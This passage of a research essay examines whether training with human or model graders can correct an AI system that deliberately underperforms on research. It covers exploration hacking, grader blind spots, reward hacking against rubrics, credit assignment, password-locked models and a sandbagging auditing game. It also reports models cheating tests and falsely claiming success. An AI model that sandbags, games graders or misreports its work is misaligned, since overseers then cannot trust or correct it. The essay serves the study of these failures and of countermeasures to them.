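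The gap is much narrower among the top papers. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If one committee chose a paper, the other had about an 11% chance of choosing it too, compared with about 3% for papers the first committee didn't choose. The numbers are small, and the committees also considered how many people a talk would interest. Still, this comparison matters most for correcting a system that deliberately underperforms.

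Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score is personal opinion. They split the score that reviewer j gives to paper i into three parts:

y(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j).

Here f(i) is the quality that all reviewers see in paper i, b(j) is reviewer j's general generosity or harshness, and e(i, j) is reviewer j's own opinion of paper i. The estimated variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

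Averaging over reviewers should cancel much of this variation. If their opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-person committees would have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, so averaging helped less than this simple model predicts.

Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent decisions can still be wrong, since two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly. They therefore compared the 2014 scores with citation counts seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For 680 rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but struggled to identify strong ones.

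That conclusion may be a little strong, because citations measure influence more than quality, and looking only at papers that already scored well weakens any correlation. But reviewers did miss some very influential work. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than any other score did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing made reviewers more confident and later made the papers easier to cite. This hints that reviewers respond systematically to presentation, but it does not establish that clear papers got higher marks than they deserved. The two experiments mostly measured random disagreement.

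### Scores before and after the work is done

Conference reviewers judge finished papers. A developer who wanted grades sooner could ask experts to score research ideas before anyone spends months on them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such early scores predict the scores given after the ideas are carried out.

Si and his co-authors started with 43 ideas for research on language models, which experts had already scored without knowing who wrote them. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human researchers had written the other 19. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out and then wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10.

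| Source of the idea | Overall score, idea | Overall score, finished project | Effectiveness, idea | Effectiveness, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.4 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The AI ideas lost about two points overall and the human ideas about 0.6. Random error would mostly cancel in these averages, so the difference suggests that the first reviewers systematically overrated the AI ideas. The finished AI projects also scored lower than the human ones, but that difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once.

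The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Reviewers who saw only an idea often assumed that the method would work. Those who saw the finished project could check whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the first group had rarely mentioned. Some AI proposals included plans that proved impractical. Reviewers praised one for a planned study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried out the project used automatic scoring instead. Six AI ideas had a human study replaced in this way, although excluding them from the analysis did not change the result. It is easy to promise an ambitious study in a proposal, so a grader who rewards the promise is rewarding something close to a surface quality.

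Early scores also predicted later scores poorly within each group. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The study could easily have missed a modest relationship, because it covered few projects and both sets of scores were noisy. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and other kinds of research may be easier to judge in advance. But if the pattern holds more widely, a system could earn high grades with exciting proposals that it expects to fail.

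### Language models as reviewers

Expert reviews are too slow and expensive to supply the grades for a large training run, so developers would probably get most grades from language models. Tests of these models as reviewers have found several errors that look systematic.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which model reviewers focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than experts did. This bias makes deliberate underperformance harder to catch, because a model can easily hold back by writing a technically sound but unambitious paper. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites other work in which models gave inflated scores and shallow reviews. Its own experiment found that current models remain vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a submission contains instructions to the model reviewing it.

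Models may also prefer papers that models wrote. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers accepted 78% of model-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. In direct comparisons between papers on the same topic, the model-written paper won 66% of the time and the human-written one 26%. These figures alone do not establish a bias, since the model-written papers could have been better. However, *BadScientist* (2025) found that model reviewers often recommended accepting fabricated papers, even after raising concerns about their integrity.

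### Agents' papers before expert judges

The best-placed human grader is probably someone who has already spent months on the same question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) used such graders to evaluate research by AI agents. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model has changed. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a top conference.

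They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on them within hours, and presented the negative results as substantial findings. One author called the step from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion "a huge leap".

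The study also provides a small test of model reviewers. The agents sent drafts to a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. Over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. But it was milder than they were, usually choosing "weak reject", and it listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones. The agents responded to its reviews mostly by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts.

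Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better here at judging research than at producing it. If so, a model's reviews could serve as a training reward for better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The human verdicts have a similar limitation, because rejecting two clearly poor papers does not show that the reviewers can tell excellent work from plausible work.

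The sample is also very small, with one main run on each of two questions, two pilot runs, and a repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approach to the question, and were co-authors of the study. Each additional question would need a willing expert and days of reviewing.

These failures are not evidence of deliberate underperformance. The team reviewed the logs and found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make their papers more convincing. But both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Poor judgement, carelessness or holding back would each explain this.

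### Errors that survive training for approval

A grader's blind spots matter more once developers train a system on the grades. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training on human feedback made people approve of a model's answers more often without making the answers more correct. Those models are now old, but newer ones also misreport their work under some conditions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These are not rates for ordinary work, and they do not measure how often a reviewer would believe a false claim.

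Bowkis and his co-authors, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more alignment research. This research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They assume that the agents have no hidden aims and do not deliberately sabotage the work. Even then, they argue, training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

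A numerical example with the penalised training objective from the previous section illustrates the effect. Suppose 10% of a system's reports contain an obvious error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time. Another 10% contain a subtle error, which reviewers catch 10% of the time, and the rest are sound. The system loses one point for each caught error, and b is 0.2. After training, obvious errors appear in only 0.1% of reports, but subtle ones still appear in 7%. The share of flawed reports in which reviewers miss the error rises from 50% to 89%.

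The research has still improved, because the share of all reports with an error that reviewers miss has fallen from 10% to about 6%. Training makes the research worse only if the subtle error also makes a report more attractive, for instance by turning a weak result into an impressive one. If that adds 0.3 points to the average grade, training spreads the subtle error to 25% of reports, and reviewers miss an error in 23% of all reports. The harm from training for approval therefore depends on how often a hidden error gets a higher grade than honest work.

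Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, an agent might write a test of whether another model is scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test might read the name and realise it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Reviewers may also rush if agents produce research faster than people can read it, and some arguments may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

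Reviewers may not expect some errors, such as invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1%, contained fabricated citations. Anyone can look up a reference, but reviewers have had little reason to do so routinely because few human authors would invent one by accident. The 1% figure leaves out rejected papers, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss fabricated citations.

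The broader claim that AI-generated research will contain more undetected errors than human research is still a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test of part of it. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with an agent's help.

A system that underperforms on purpose could exploit the same blind spots without making any errors. It could leave out a better idea, and even a checker that caught every error would pass its report.

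### Whether checking is easier than doing

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued that evaluating research is easier than producing it. If he is right, people can supervise systems that are better at research than they are. His view is plausible. A reader can often follow a proof that took years to find, or notice that an experiment lacks a control without being able to design a better experiment. Similarly, in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, model reviewers pointed out flaws that the agents could not fix.

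Si and colleagues found that experts could not reliably tell which ideas would work until someone had spent about 100 hours on each. A finished project may be easier to check than to carry out, but graders may not be able to judge a proposal properly until someone has carried it out.

Even if Leike's claim is true in general, reviewers may still be unable to correct a system that deliberately underperforms. A reviewer can see that a report is bad without being able to write a good one. But to see that a good report falls short of what its author could have done, the reviewer may need to know what the better report would contain, which makes evaluating the work nearly as hard as producing it.

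Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that how hard research is to evaluate depends on the kind of research. Evaluation is easiest for what he calls "number-go-up" research, which aims to improve a clear numerical measure. It is harder for what he calls normal science, where researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or a piece of mathematics is correct, but people have a good record of judging such work. It is hardest for conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people can do little more than think about whether an argument is right.

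Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating alignment research because much of it looks to him like normal science. He also notes that other fields face similar evaluation problems, which gives companies a commercial reason to work on them. But he warns that a scheming system might withhold good research even from people who could recognise it.

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about empirical work. They agree that some tasks have clear criteria for success, but point out that many of these tasks involve judgement calls. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a test environment and interpret the results. Because alignment researchers also cannot safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, they have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or artificial tests, and judge how much they can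 infer about the real system.

The NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers, even though machine-learning papers are largely empirical or mathematical. This is compatible with Carlsmith's optimism, which rests on the long-term record of scientific fields, in which other researchers repeat experiments and build on the results. Physicists did give up the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, but only after decades of further work. Training requires grades much sooner. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers spent an average of 53 minutes on each review.

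How well a developer can grade research therefore depends on the task and on how long the developer can wait. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Research task | How reliably people or programs can grade it | How soon | Main weakness of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising a metric | High for the metric itself | Minutes to days | The metric may not capture what matters |
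| Debugging | High where tests cover the fault | Minutes to hours | Tests may miss other faults |
| Designing an experiment | Moderate; better once results exist | Hours for a first opinion, weeks or months for results | Reviewers of a plan tend to assume that the method will work and overlook missing comparisons |
| Interpreting a result | Moderate for obvious overclaiming, low for what the result implies elsewhere | Hours for overclaiming, months or years for follow-up work | Reviewers may share the author's mistaken assumptions |
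| Choosing a direction | Low | Months to years | Early scores barely predict how projects turn out |

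## Sparse grades, few graded projects and behaviour that is never tried

Training may fail to correct a system that holds back even if the grader has no systematic error and, on average, scores excellent reports slightly higher than mediocre ones. Given enough time, training with such a grader should work, but a long project yields only one grade, a developer can grade only a limited number of projects, and training cannot reinforce work that the system never submits.

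### One grade for hundreds of decisions

A research agent makes a long series of decisions, such as which question to pursue, which experiment to run first and when to give up on an idea. When the only grade comes at the end, training has to divide credit among those decisions. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

The crudest solution is to give every decision the same credit. GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, does this. In its simplest form it calculates an advantage for each attempt,

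A_i = R_i − (average grade of the group),

where R_i is the grade of attempt i. A positive advantage makes every token in the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time.) As Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, points out, one wrong action near the start of a run then brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes the two errors that follow: training reinforces useless steps in successful runs and suppresses useful steps in failed ones.

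Over many runs these errors cancel, but longer projects need more runs. Suppose a project consists of T decisions, and each independently raises or lowers the final grade by one point with equal chance. Anyone trying to measure the effect of one decision has to do so against the variation from the other T − 1, which has a variance of T − 1. For a given precision, the number of graded projects grows in proportion to that variance, so a project of 200 decisions needs about ten times as many grades as a project of 20. Zhang gives a similar rough estimate. In a run of 100 turns with a pass/fail grade, the signal about any single action is about 100 times weaker, relative to the noise, than it is for a single answer. (A turn is one response from the model plus whatever its tools return.)

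How much it protects an underperforming system to give every decision equal credit for the final grade depends on where the system holds back. If it makes little effort throughout a project, nearly every decision has the same fault, so equal credit does little harm. Equal credit matters much more if the system passes over its most promising idea and then works honestly on the second-best one. The final grade then reflects hundreds of good decisions and one bad one, and if the project goes well, training reinforces the bad decision along with the good ones.

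Success in research may often depend on a few hard steps. *AREX* (2026), which trains agents for long research searches, reports that routine steps are often easy to imitate, while a few harder steps matter more for success.

Zhang proves that even a complete log of an agent's actions and grades may not show whether an action helped or hurt. For example, an agent might use method A on clean data and method B on messy data and earn the top grade on every project, while the log omits the state of the data. A might work everywhere and B only on messy data, or B might work everywhere and A only on clean data. The log would be the same in both cases. To find out which is true, the developer has to restore everything to how it was before the decision and rerun the project with the other choice. That can take seconds for a mathematics problem, but for a research project it could take all the weeks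 that remained after the decision.

### When every attempt gets the same grade

Comparing attempts within a group also means that a group of identical grades teaches the system nothing. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses a common version of the formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's grades:

A_i = (R_i − average) / (standard deviation).

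If every report in the group gets a 7, each grade equals the group average, so the algorithm sets all the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the part of the update that depends on the grades then vanishes, leaving only the penalty for moving away from the starting model, if the trainer uses one. This happens even when one report is excellent and the other seven are mediocre, if the grader gives all eight the same grade.

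As training removes bad reports, more groups contain none. Once bad reports are down to 1% of the output, about 92% of groups of eight have no bad reports. If the grader gives all other reports the same score, those groups contribute nothing to training.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that without division by the standard deviation, the update shrinks as the grades in a group move closer together. With the division, a small difference can produce as large an advantage as a big one. Grades of 7, 7, 7 and 7.1 give the last report an advantage of 1.73, the same as grades of 2, 2, 2 and 7. This is useful when the extra tenth of a point reflects better work. When it is random error, the system takes a full-sized step in a random direction, and the error cancels out only over more groups.

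*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several ways to avoid wasting groups: drawing new groups until the grades differ, skipping prompts likely to produce identical grades, or building an update from the model's own uncertainty about each token. Drawing new groups works well when every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails, because attempts at another problem may give mixed results. It works less well when the grades are tied because the grader cannot recognise quality. The trainer then keeps drawing until a bad report turns up, and the system learns again to avoid bad reports.

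### How many graded projects training needs

A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of scale. To tell two averages apart, a researcher needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

observations of each kind. Here σ is the standard deviation of the grades, δ is the true difference between the averages, and the constants correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists). Suppose grades scatter with a standard deviation of 2 and held-back work averages 0.2 points lower than full effort. Telling the two apart then takes about 1,570 graded projects of each kind. With a gap of 1 point, it takes about 63.

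A standard deviation of 2 is high but not absurd, since the variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS reviews imply one of about 1.7 for a single reviewer's scores.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, is not a significance test, so these numbers show scale only. Training does not wait for proof before it changes the model, and it can benefit from a difference too small for anyone to confirm. But it also follows random error. In the simple model where a system makes a full effort with probability p, the gap between the grades pushes steadily towards effort, while the scatter pushes up or down at random. After n projects the steady push has grown in proportion to n and the typical random push in proportion to √n. If p changes little in the meantime, the two are equal when

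n = (σ/δ)² / [p(1 − p)].

The table compares this number with the result of the significance test, again with a standard deviation of 2.

| Gap between average grades | Significance test, projects of each kind | Steady push equals random push, p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1,570 | 400 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 1 point | 63 | 16 | 44 | 400 |

If training uses far fewer graded projects than the last three columns show, whether full effort becomes more common depends more on luck than on the quality of the work. The number of projects needed also grows quickly when the system rarely makes a full effort, because most grades then compare one deliberately weak attempt with another.

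Thousands of grades are easy to get for short tasks. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used 3,837 short problems in its coding experiments. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. They went through each set five times, with a language model as the grader.

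Research projects take much longer. If 3,140 projects (1,570 of each kind) each took the 100 hours that researchers spent on an idea in the study by Si and colleagues, they would require 314,000 hours, or more than 150 years of full-time work. Agents would be cheaper and could work in parallel. At the $3,000 model budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each paper, model costs for all 3,140 projects would be about $9.4 million, which a large AI company could afford.

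Qualified graders are harder to recruit, since Kirgis and colleagues relied on people who had already spent months on the same question. Running projects in parallel also doesn't shorten the wait when a grade depends on how a line of research turns out years later. The shortage is therefore worst for judgements about research direction. A gap of 1 point would be manageable for projects that experts can grade within days.

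Developers can also reduce the scatter in grades. Comparing attempts at the same project, as GRPO does, removes the effect of differences in difficulty between projects, and averaging several graders removes part of the random error. If these measures cut the standard deviation from 2 to 1, the number of projects needed of each kind falls from 1,570 to about 390.

### Behaviour that never appears

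Training can use a grade only after the system has produced the work. If a behaviour has probability p on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A behaviour with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts, and a developer training a system on research projects has far fewer attempts than that. If the system writes an excellent report one time in a hundred, 50 projects have about a 39% chance of including one, and it takes about 300 projects to raise that chance to 95%. One excellent report is also usually not enough, because a single update usually changes the probability of another very little.

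Good behaviour can be rare and hard to find even when a system isn't withholding it, which is a common difficulty in reinforcement learning. In exploration hacking, a system deliberately withholds good work so that training cannot reinforce it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that leading models did not do so spontaneously as of April 2026, although they could reason about it when they had enough information about their training.

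Stastny and Shlegeris of Redwood Research argue that exploration hacking is much harder for a system that does not know which behaviour is best. It is easiest when the system knows which action is rewarded and is unlikely to take it by chance, as with a secret fact that it can leave out. Research is often less predictable, because a capable researcher with ten promising ideas may not know which will work. A system in that position may hand in excellent work by accident.

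### Whether one slip would unravel the rest

Such accidents could matter well beyond the task where they happen, as Ryan Greenblatt argued in March 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*. Suppose a system avoids many kinds of good work but does one of them by accident. The grader scores it highly, and training makes it more likely. The update may also weaken the general tendency to hold back, since that tendency is part of what made the good work rare. The system then tries more of the behaviour it had been avoiding, the grader rewards that too, and each success makes the next more likely.

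To keep underperforming despite this training, the system would have to accept some good behaviour while avoiding the rest, and keep updates to one from affecting the other. Greenblatt thinks this might be difficult. It would be harder still if developers trained several different systems on the best attempt that any of them produced. The systems would then have to coordinate on exactly which behaviour to avoid, and do so again each time one of them produced behaviour they had meant to avoid.

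The evidence for such a cascade is weak, as Greenblatt acknowledges. It comes from experiments on the password-locked models, in which Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the models' hidden ability without the password. Reinforcement learning often recovered most of this ability if the model's starting answers were good enough. But it needed a moderate number of examples, which Greenblatt counts as some evidence against a rapid cascade.

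Another experiment looked for the cascade more directly. The researchers trained strong models to perform poorly, then trained them on a few examples of intermediate quality. If this second step weakened a general tendency to hold back, the models should have ended up performing better than the examples. They may have done so slightly, but the effect was inconsistent. A little of this training may also have made later reinforcement learning more effective, though the evidence was inconclusive.

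These models had no aims of their own to protect and probably did not understand that they were underperforming, so a system that held back for a reason might respond differently. Greenblatt's open questions include whether cascades happen at all and how exploration hacking would work on tasks that take a person hours.

The unravelling argument also requires a grader that recognises when the model accidentally does better work. In the three-report example, the model regularly produces excellent reports by accident, but the grader scores them no higher than mediocre ones. Training therefore never favours them, and the cascade cannot begin.

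A weak grader therefore makes exploration hacking unnecessary. The system can occasionally hand in excellent work and still keep its habit of underperforming, so it doesn't need to understand its training, predict which work would score well or avoid mistakes.

More exploration does not help when the grade is wrong. Developers can make a system's attempts more varied or collect attempts from several systems, and plans to train models through debate also depend on adequate exploration. With an informative grader, exploration gives training more good work to reinforce. But if the grader scores excellent and mediocre reports equally, training does not favour the excellent ones, however many there are. And if the grader systematically overrates polish, a wider search is more likely to find the reports it overrates most.

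### Grades for individual steps

The main response to sparse grades is to grade the steps of a project as well as the result. A model that grades steps is called a process reward model. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of long-running agents, describes the standard evidence for this approach, a comparison by Lightman and colleagues on mathematics problems. Grading every step of a solution produced a significantly better reward model than grading only the final answer, but it required 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. According to the survey, collecting judgements on this scale is unlikely to be affordable for each new agent task.

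Researchers therefore try to produce the step grades automatically. One method has the model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This works in mathematics because finishing a solution takes little compute and a program can check the answer. In research, each attempt would mean carrying out the rest of the project.

Several methods from 2026 train agents that search for information over many turns. *FALCA* grades the whole run, the progress in each segment and the quality of each turn. *ABSeeker* trains on rewards for individual steps, and *AREX* adds extra credit for key steps to the outcome grade.

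Grades for single steps are finer but noisier than grades for whole runs. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two, setting the balance at each step by the probability the model assigned to its own response. It reports the highest average success of the methods it compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping.

These results are encouraging for tasks with a clear outcome, but research projects are longer and harder to grade. According to Zhang, researchers have tested current methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, whereas software agents often take 50 to 100 turns or more and research agents can run for days. Only nine of the 27 agent papers Zhang audited repeated their training runs. Zhang also describes credit assignment as largely unsolved when the final grade is uncertain, such as a judgement of whether an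 experiment was informative.

How much step grades would save depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each project has 100 graded steps, and holding back lowers every step's grade by 0.2 points, with the same scatter as before. If the errors were independent, 16 projects of each kind would do the work of 1,570. But a grader who forms a good first impression of a project may overrate many of its steps. If the errors on any two steps have correlation r, then m step grades are worth only

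m / [1 + (m − 1) · r]

independent ones. With r = 0.1, 100 step grades are worth about nine, and the developer needs about 170 projects of each kind. With r = 0.3, they are worth about three, and the number rises to about 480. This is still a useful saving, but much less than the number of grades suggests.

If the system deliberately underperforms at a single decision, grading that decision separately avoids the noise from the others. But the grader must then judge the decision itself, often before anyone knows the result. In the study by Si and colleagues, early scores barely predicted how projects turned out. The decisions that matter most, such as which idea to pursue, may therefore be the hardest to grade individually.

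Step graders can also make systematic errors. *The Horizon Gap* reports that process reward models tend to reward steps that look plausible unless their training ties the grades to some outside check. One method judges a solution by its worst remaining step instead of by the sum of its step grades, which makes it harder to hide a bad step among good ones. This helps against errors, but it may miss a system that passes over its best idea, because that system may not take any bad steps.

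Greenblatt suggests a more modest form of step grading, in which people judge whether an agent completed each subtask well. Many parts of a research project, such as debugging code or reproducing a known result, can be checked even when the whole project cannot. Grading them would leave a system fewer places to hold back, though it could still do so when choosing the question or interpreting the results.

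### Rubrics

A rubric divides a grade into separate criteria. A grader, usually a language model, marks each criterion, and the final grade is a weighted average of the marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys the use of rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses rubrics to train models that search for sources and write long, cited answers. Its judge model gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the rubrics change during training.

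Rubrics can break some ties between reports. Two reports that would each get a 7 overall may meet different criteria, and training can use that difference. The grades are useful only if the grader marks each criterion accurately and the criteria capture what makes the work good.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong model to grade its answers against rubrics. Three leading models from different companies then checked the grades. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how many of the criteria that the grader newly marked as met were rejected by all three checkers.

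| Subject and grader | Share of new credit that all three checkers rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong grader | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak grader's scores kept rising after the checkers' scores had levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's performance peaked at step 200 of training and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated or merely addressed the right topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about one-seventh as many.

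*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a paper from September 2026, argues that this stage of training is robust to erroneous rewards. But it acknowledges that training with rubrics depends strongly on the quality of the model that applies them.

The strong grader did not solve the whole problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the rubric's criteria rewarded including certain content. Their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judges were language models.

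Such criteria would do little to correct a system that deliberately holds back on research. A mediocre report can meet all of them by stating its hypothesis, describing its controls and discussing its limitations. Whoever writes the rubric cannot ask for a better idea that only the system has thought of. A developer could add a criterion such as "pursues the most promising approach", but marking it would require the same judgement that the grader lacked.

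## What demonstrations and transfer from checkable tasks can fix

Two kinds of training do not need a grader who can judge research. A developer can train the system to imitate demonstrations, meaning good work by a person or another model. The developer can also train it on checkable tasks, where grades are reliable, and hope that the habit of full effort carries over to research.

### What imitation secures

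To train by imitation, the developer pairs each task with a good answer and adjusts the system's weights to make that answer more probable. Nobody has to grade the system's own attempts, and the system doesn't have to produce good work on its own first.

The training-loop calculation from the start shows how much this helps. There, training on grades nearly stops making progress when p, the probability of a full effort, is tiny. Imitation instead raises the logarithm of p, whose slope with respect to the internal number z is

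d(ln p)/dz = 1 − p.

Imitation's advantage over training on grades is largest when full effort is rarest. Suppose the system makes a full effort one time in a million. If the grades are 0.6 apart, as in the programming example, and the step size is 1, training on grades takes about 1.7 million updates to raise p, the probability of full effort, to 90%, while imitation takes about 25.

This sketch assumes that the demonstrations are excellent and that the system can reproduce them. Stastny and Shlegeris of Redwood Research state what happens otherwise. On tasks similar to the demonstrated ones, imitation secures performance up to

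min(quality of the demonstrations, quality the system reaches when imitating them).

In chess, for example, if a model still plays worse than a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' moves, it probably never had a grandmaster's ability. If it plays as well as a grandmaster, it may still be hiding superhuman ability.

Suppose a research system is better than any available researcher. It can write reports of quality 10 but hands in reports of quality 4, and the best human demonstrations have quality 7. Imitation can raise its work to 7. But nobody can demonstrate a 10, so to get from 7 to 10 the developer has to go back to grading the system's own work. If the grader can't tell a 7 from a 10, the system can keep holding back and hand in 7s.

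The system's ability to imitate can also limit what demonstrations achieve. The best way to solve a problem may differ between people and AI systems, so a system that could score 10 with its own methods might score only 5 when it works like a person. Stastny and Shlegeris give the example of a model that fails at hacking when it imitates human hackers but could succeed if it broke the task up differently. A misaligned system could hold back on the parts of a task where methods that only an AI would use work best.

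Someone also has to choose the demonstrations, and a weak grader might choose papers that are merely plausible. The developer can reduce this risk by picking old projects that later research has confirmed, but there are fewer of those, and the system may have already read about them.

### Reasoning that nobody can write out

A long research project is harder to demonstrate than a chess move. A published paper contains the result but leaves out most of the decisions and abandoned ideas behind it. A system that imitates papers therefore learns what a finished paper looks like without learning how to find the result.

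Current reasoning models also write very long chains of thought before they answer. Stastny and Shlegeris say that the only affordable way to get examples of these is to sample them from a reasoning model, which may be the model the developer distrusts.

Developers can still demonstrate parts of the work. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's notes on countermeasures, suggests having people make small corrections to a system's own run, then training the system on the corrected version. Stastny and Shlegeris suggest inserting passages of good human reasoning, showing the system how to divide up a project, or having a weaker but trusted model demonstrate subtasks. When the answer to a problem is known, a model can also write out reasoning that leads to it, although this may not resemble the reasoning needed to find an unknown answer.

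All these methods help with the parts of a project that a person or a trusted model can do. Greenblatt says it is unclear how good human examples need to be to force a system to try out better behaviour on the rest.

### Password-locked models

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested how much of password-locked models' hidden ability they could recover by retraining the models through imitation, without using the password. The locked models had about seven billion parameters. Without the password, they imitated a weaker model, which had about one billion parameters for most tasks.

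The tasks were programming, 12,500 mathematics problems, 15,439 multiple-choice questions and 3,726 pieces of faulty code whose mistakes the model had to explain.

| Retraining method | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong demonstrations, tasks with long answers | A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance |
| Strong demonstrations, multiple-choice questions | Recovering most of it took a few hundred demonstrations |
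| Strong demonstrations, explaining faulty code | A large gap remained |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B | The locked model did better than Llama 7B, but often far worse than with the password, however many demonstrations it got |
| Reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers | Recovered most of the performance on programming and faulty code, but worked poorly when the starting answers were too bad |

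These results illustrate both limits on imitation. The Llama 7B demonstrations were not good enough to bring out everything the locked model could do. The explanations of faulty code were good, but the model probably could not imitate them well. When the researchers used explanations written by the strong model itself, the locked model performed almost as well as it did with the password.

Reinforcement learning needed far more data. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 graded answers, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. Reinforcement learning also depended on reliable grades. In a variation on the programming task, the researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings of the code as the reward. The model learned faster at first, but its performance eventually got worse because the highest-rated code was not always correct.

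### Training in the auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) used larger models and an adversarial test. One team prepared five models, and a second team, the auditors, had to work out which ones were underperforming. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that underperformed by imitating the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three did not underperform, but two of those had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors, such as overusing double negatives.

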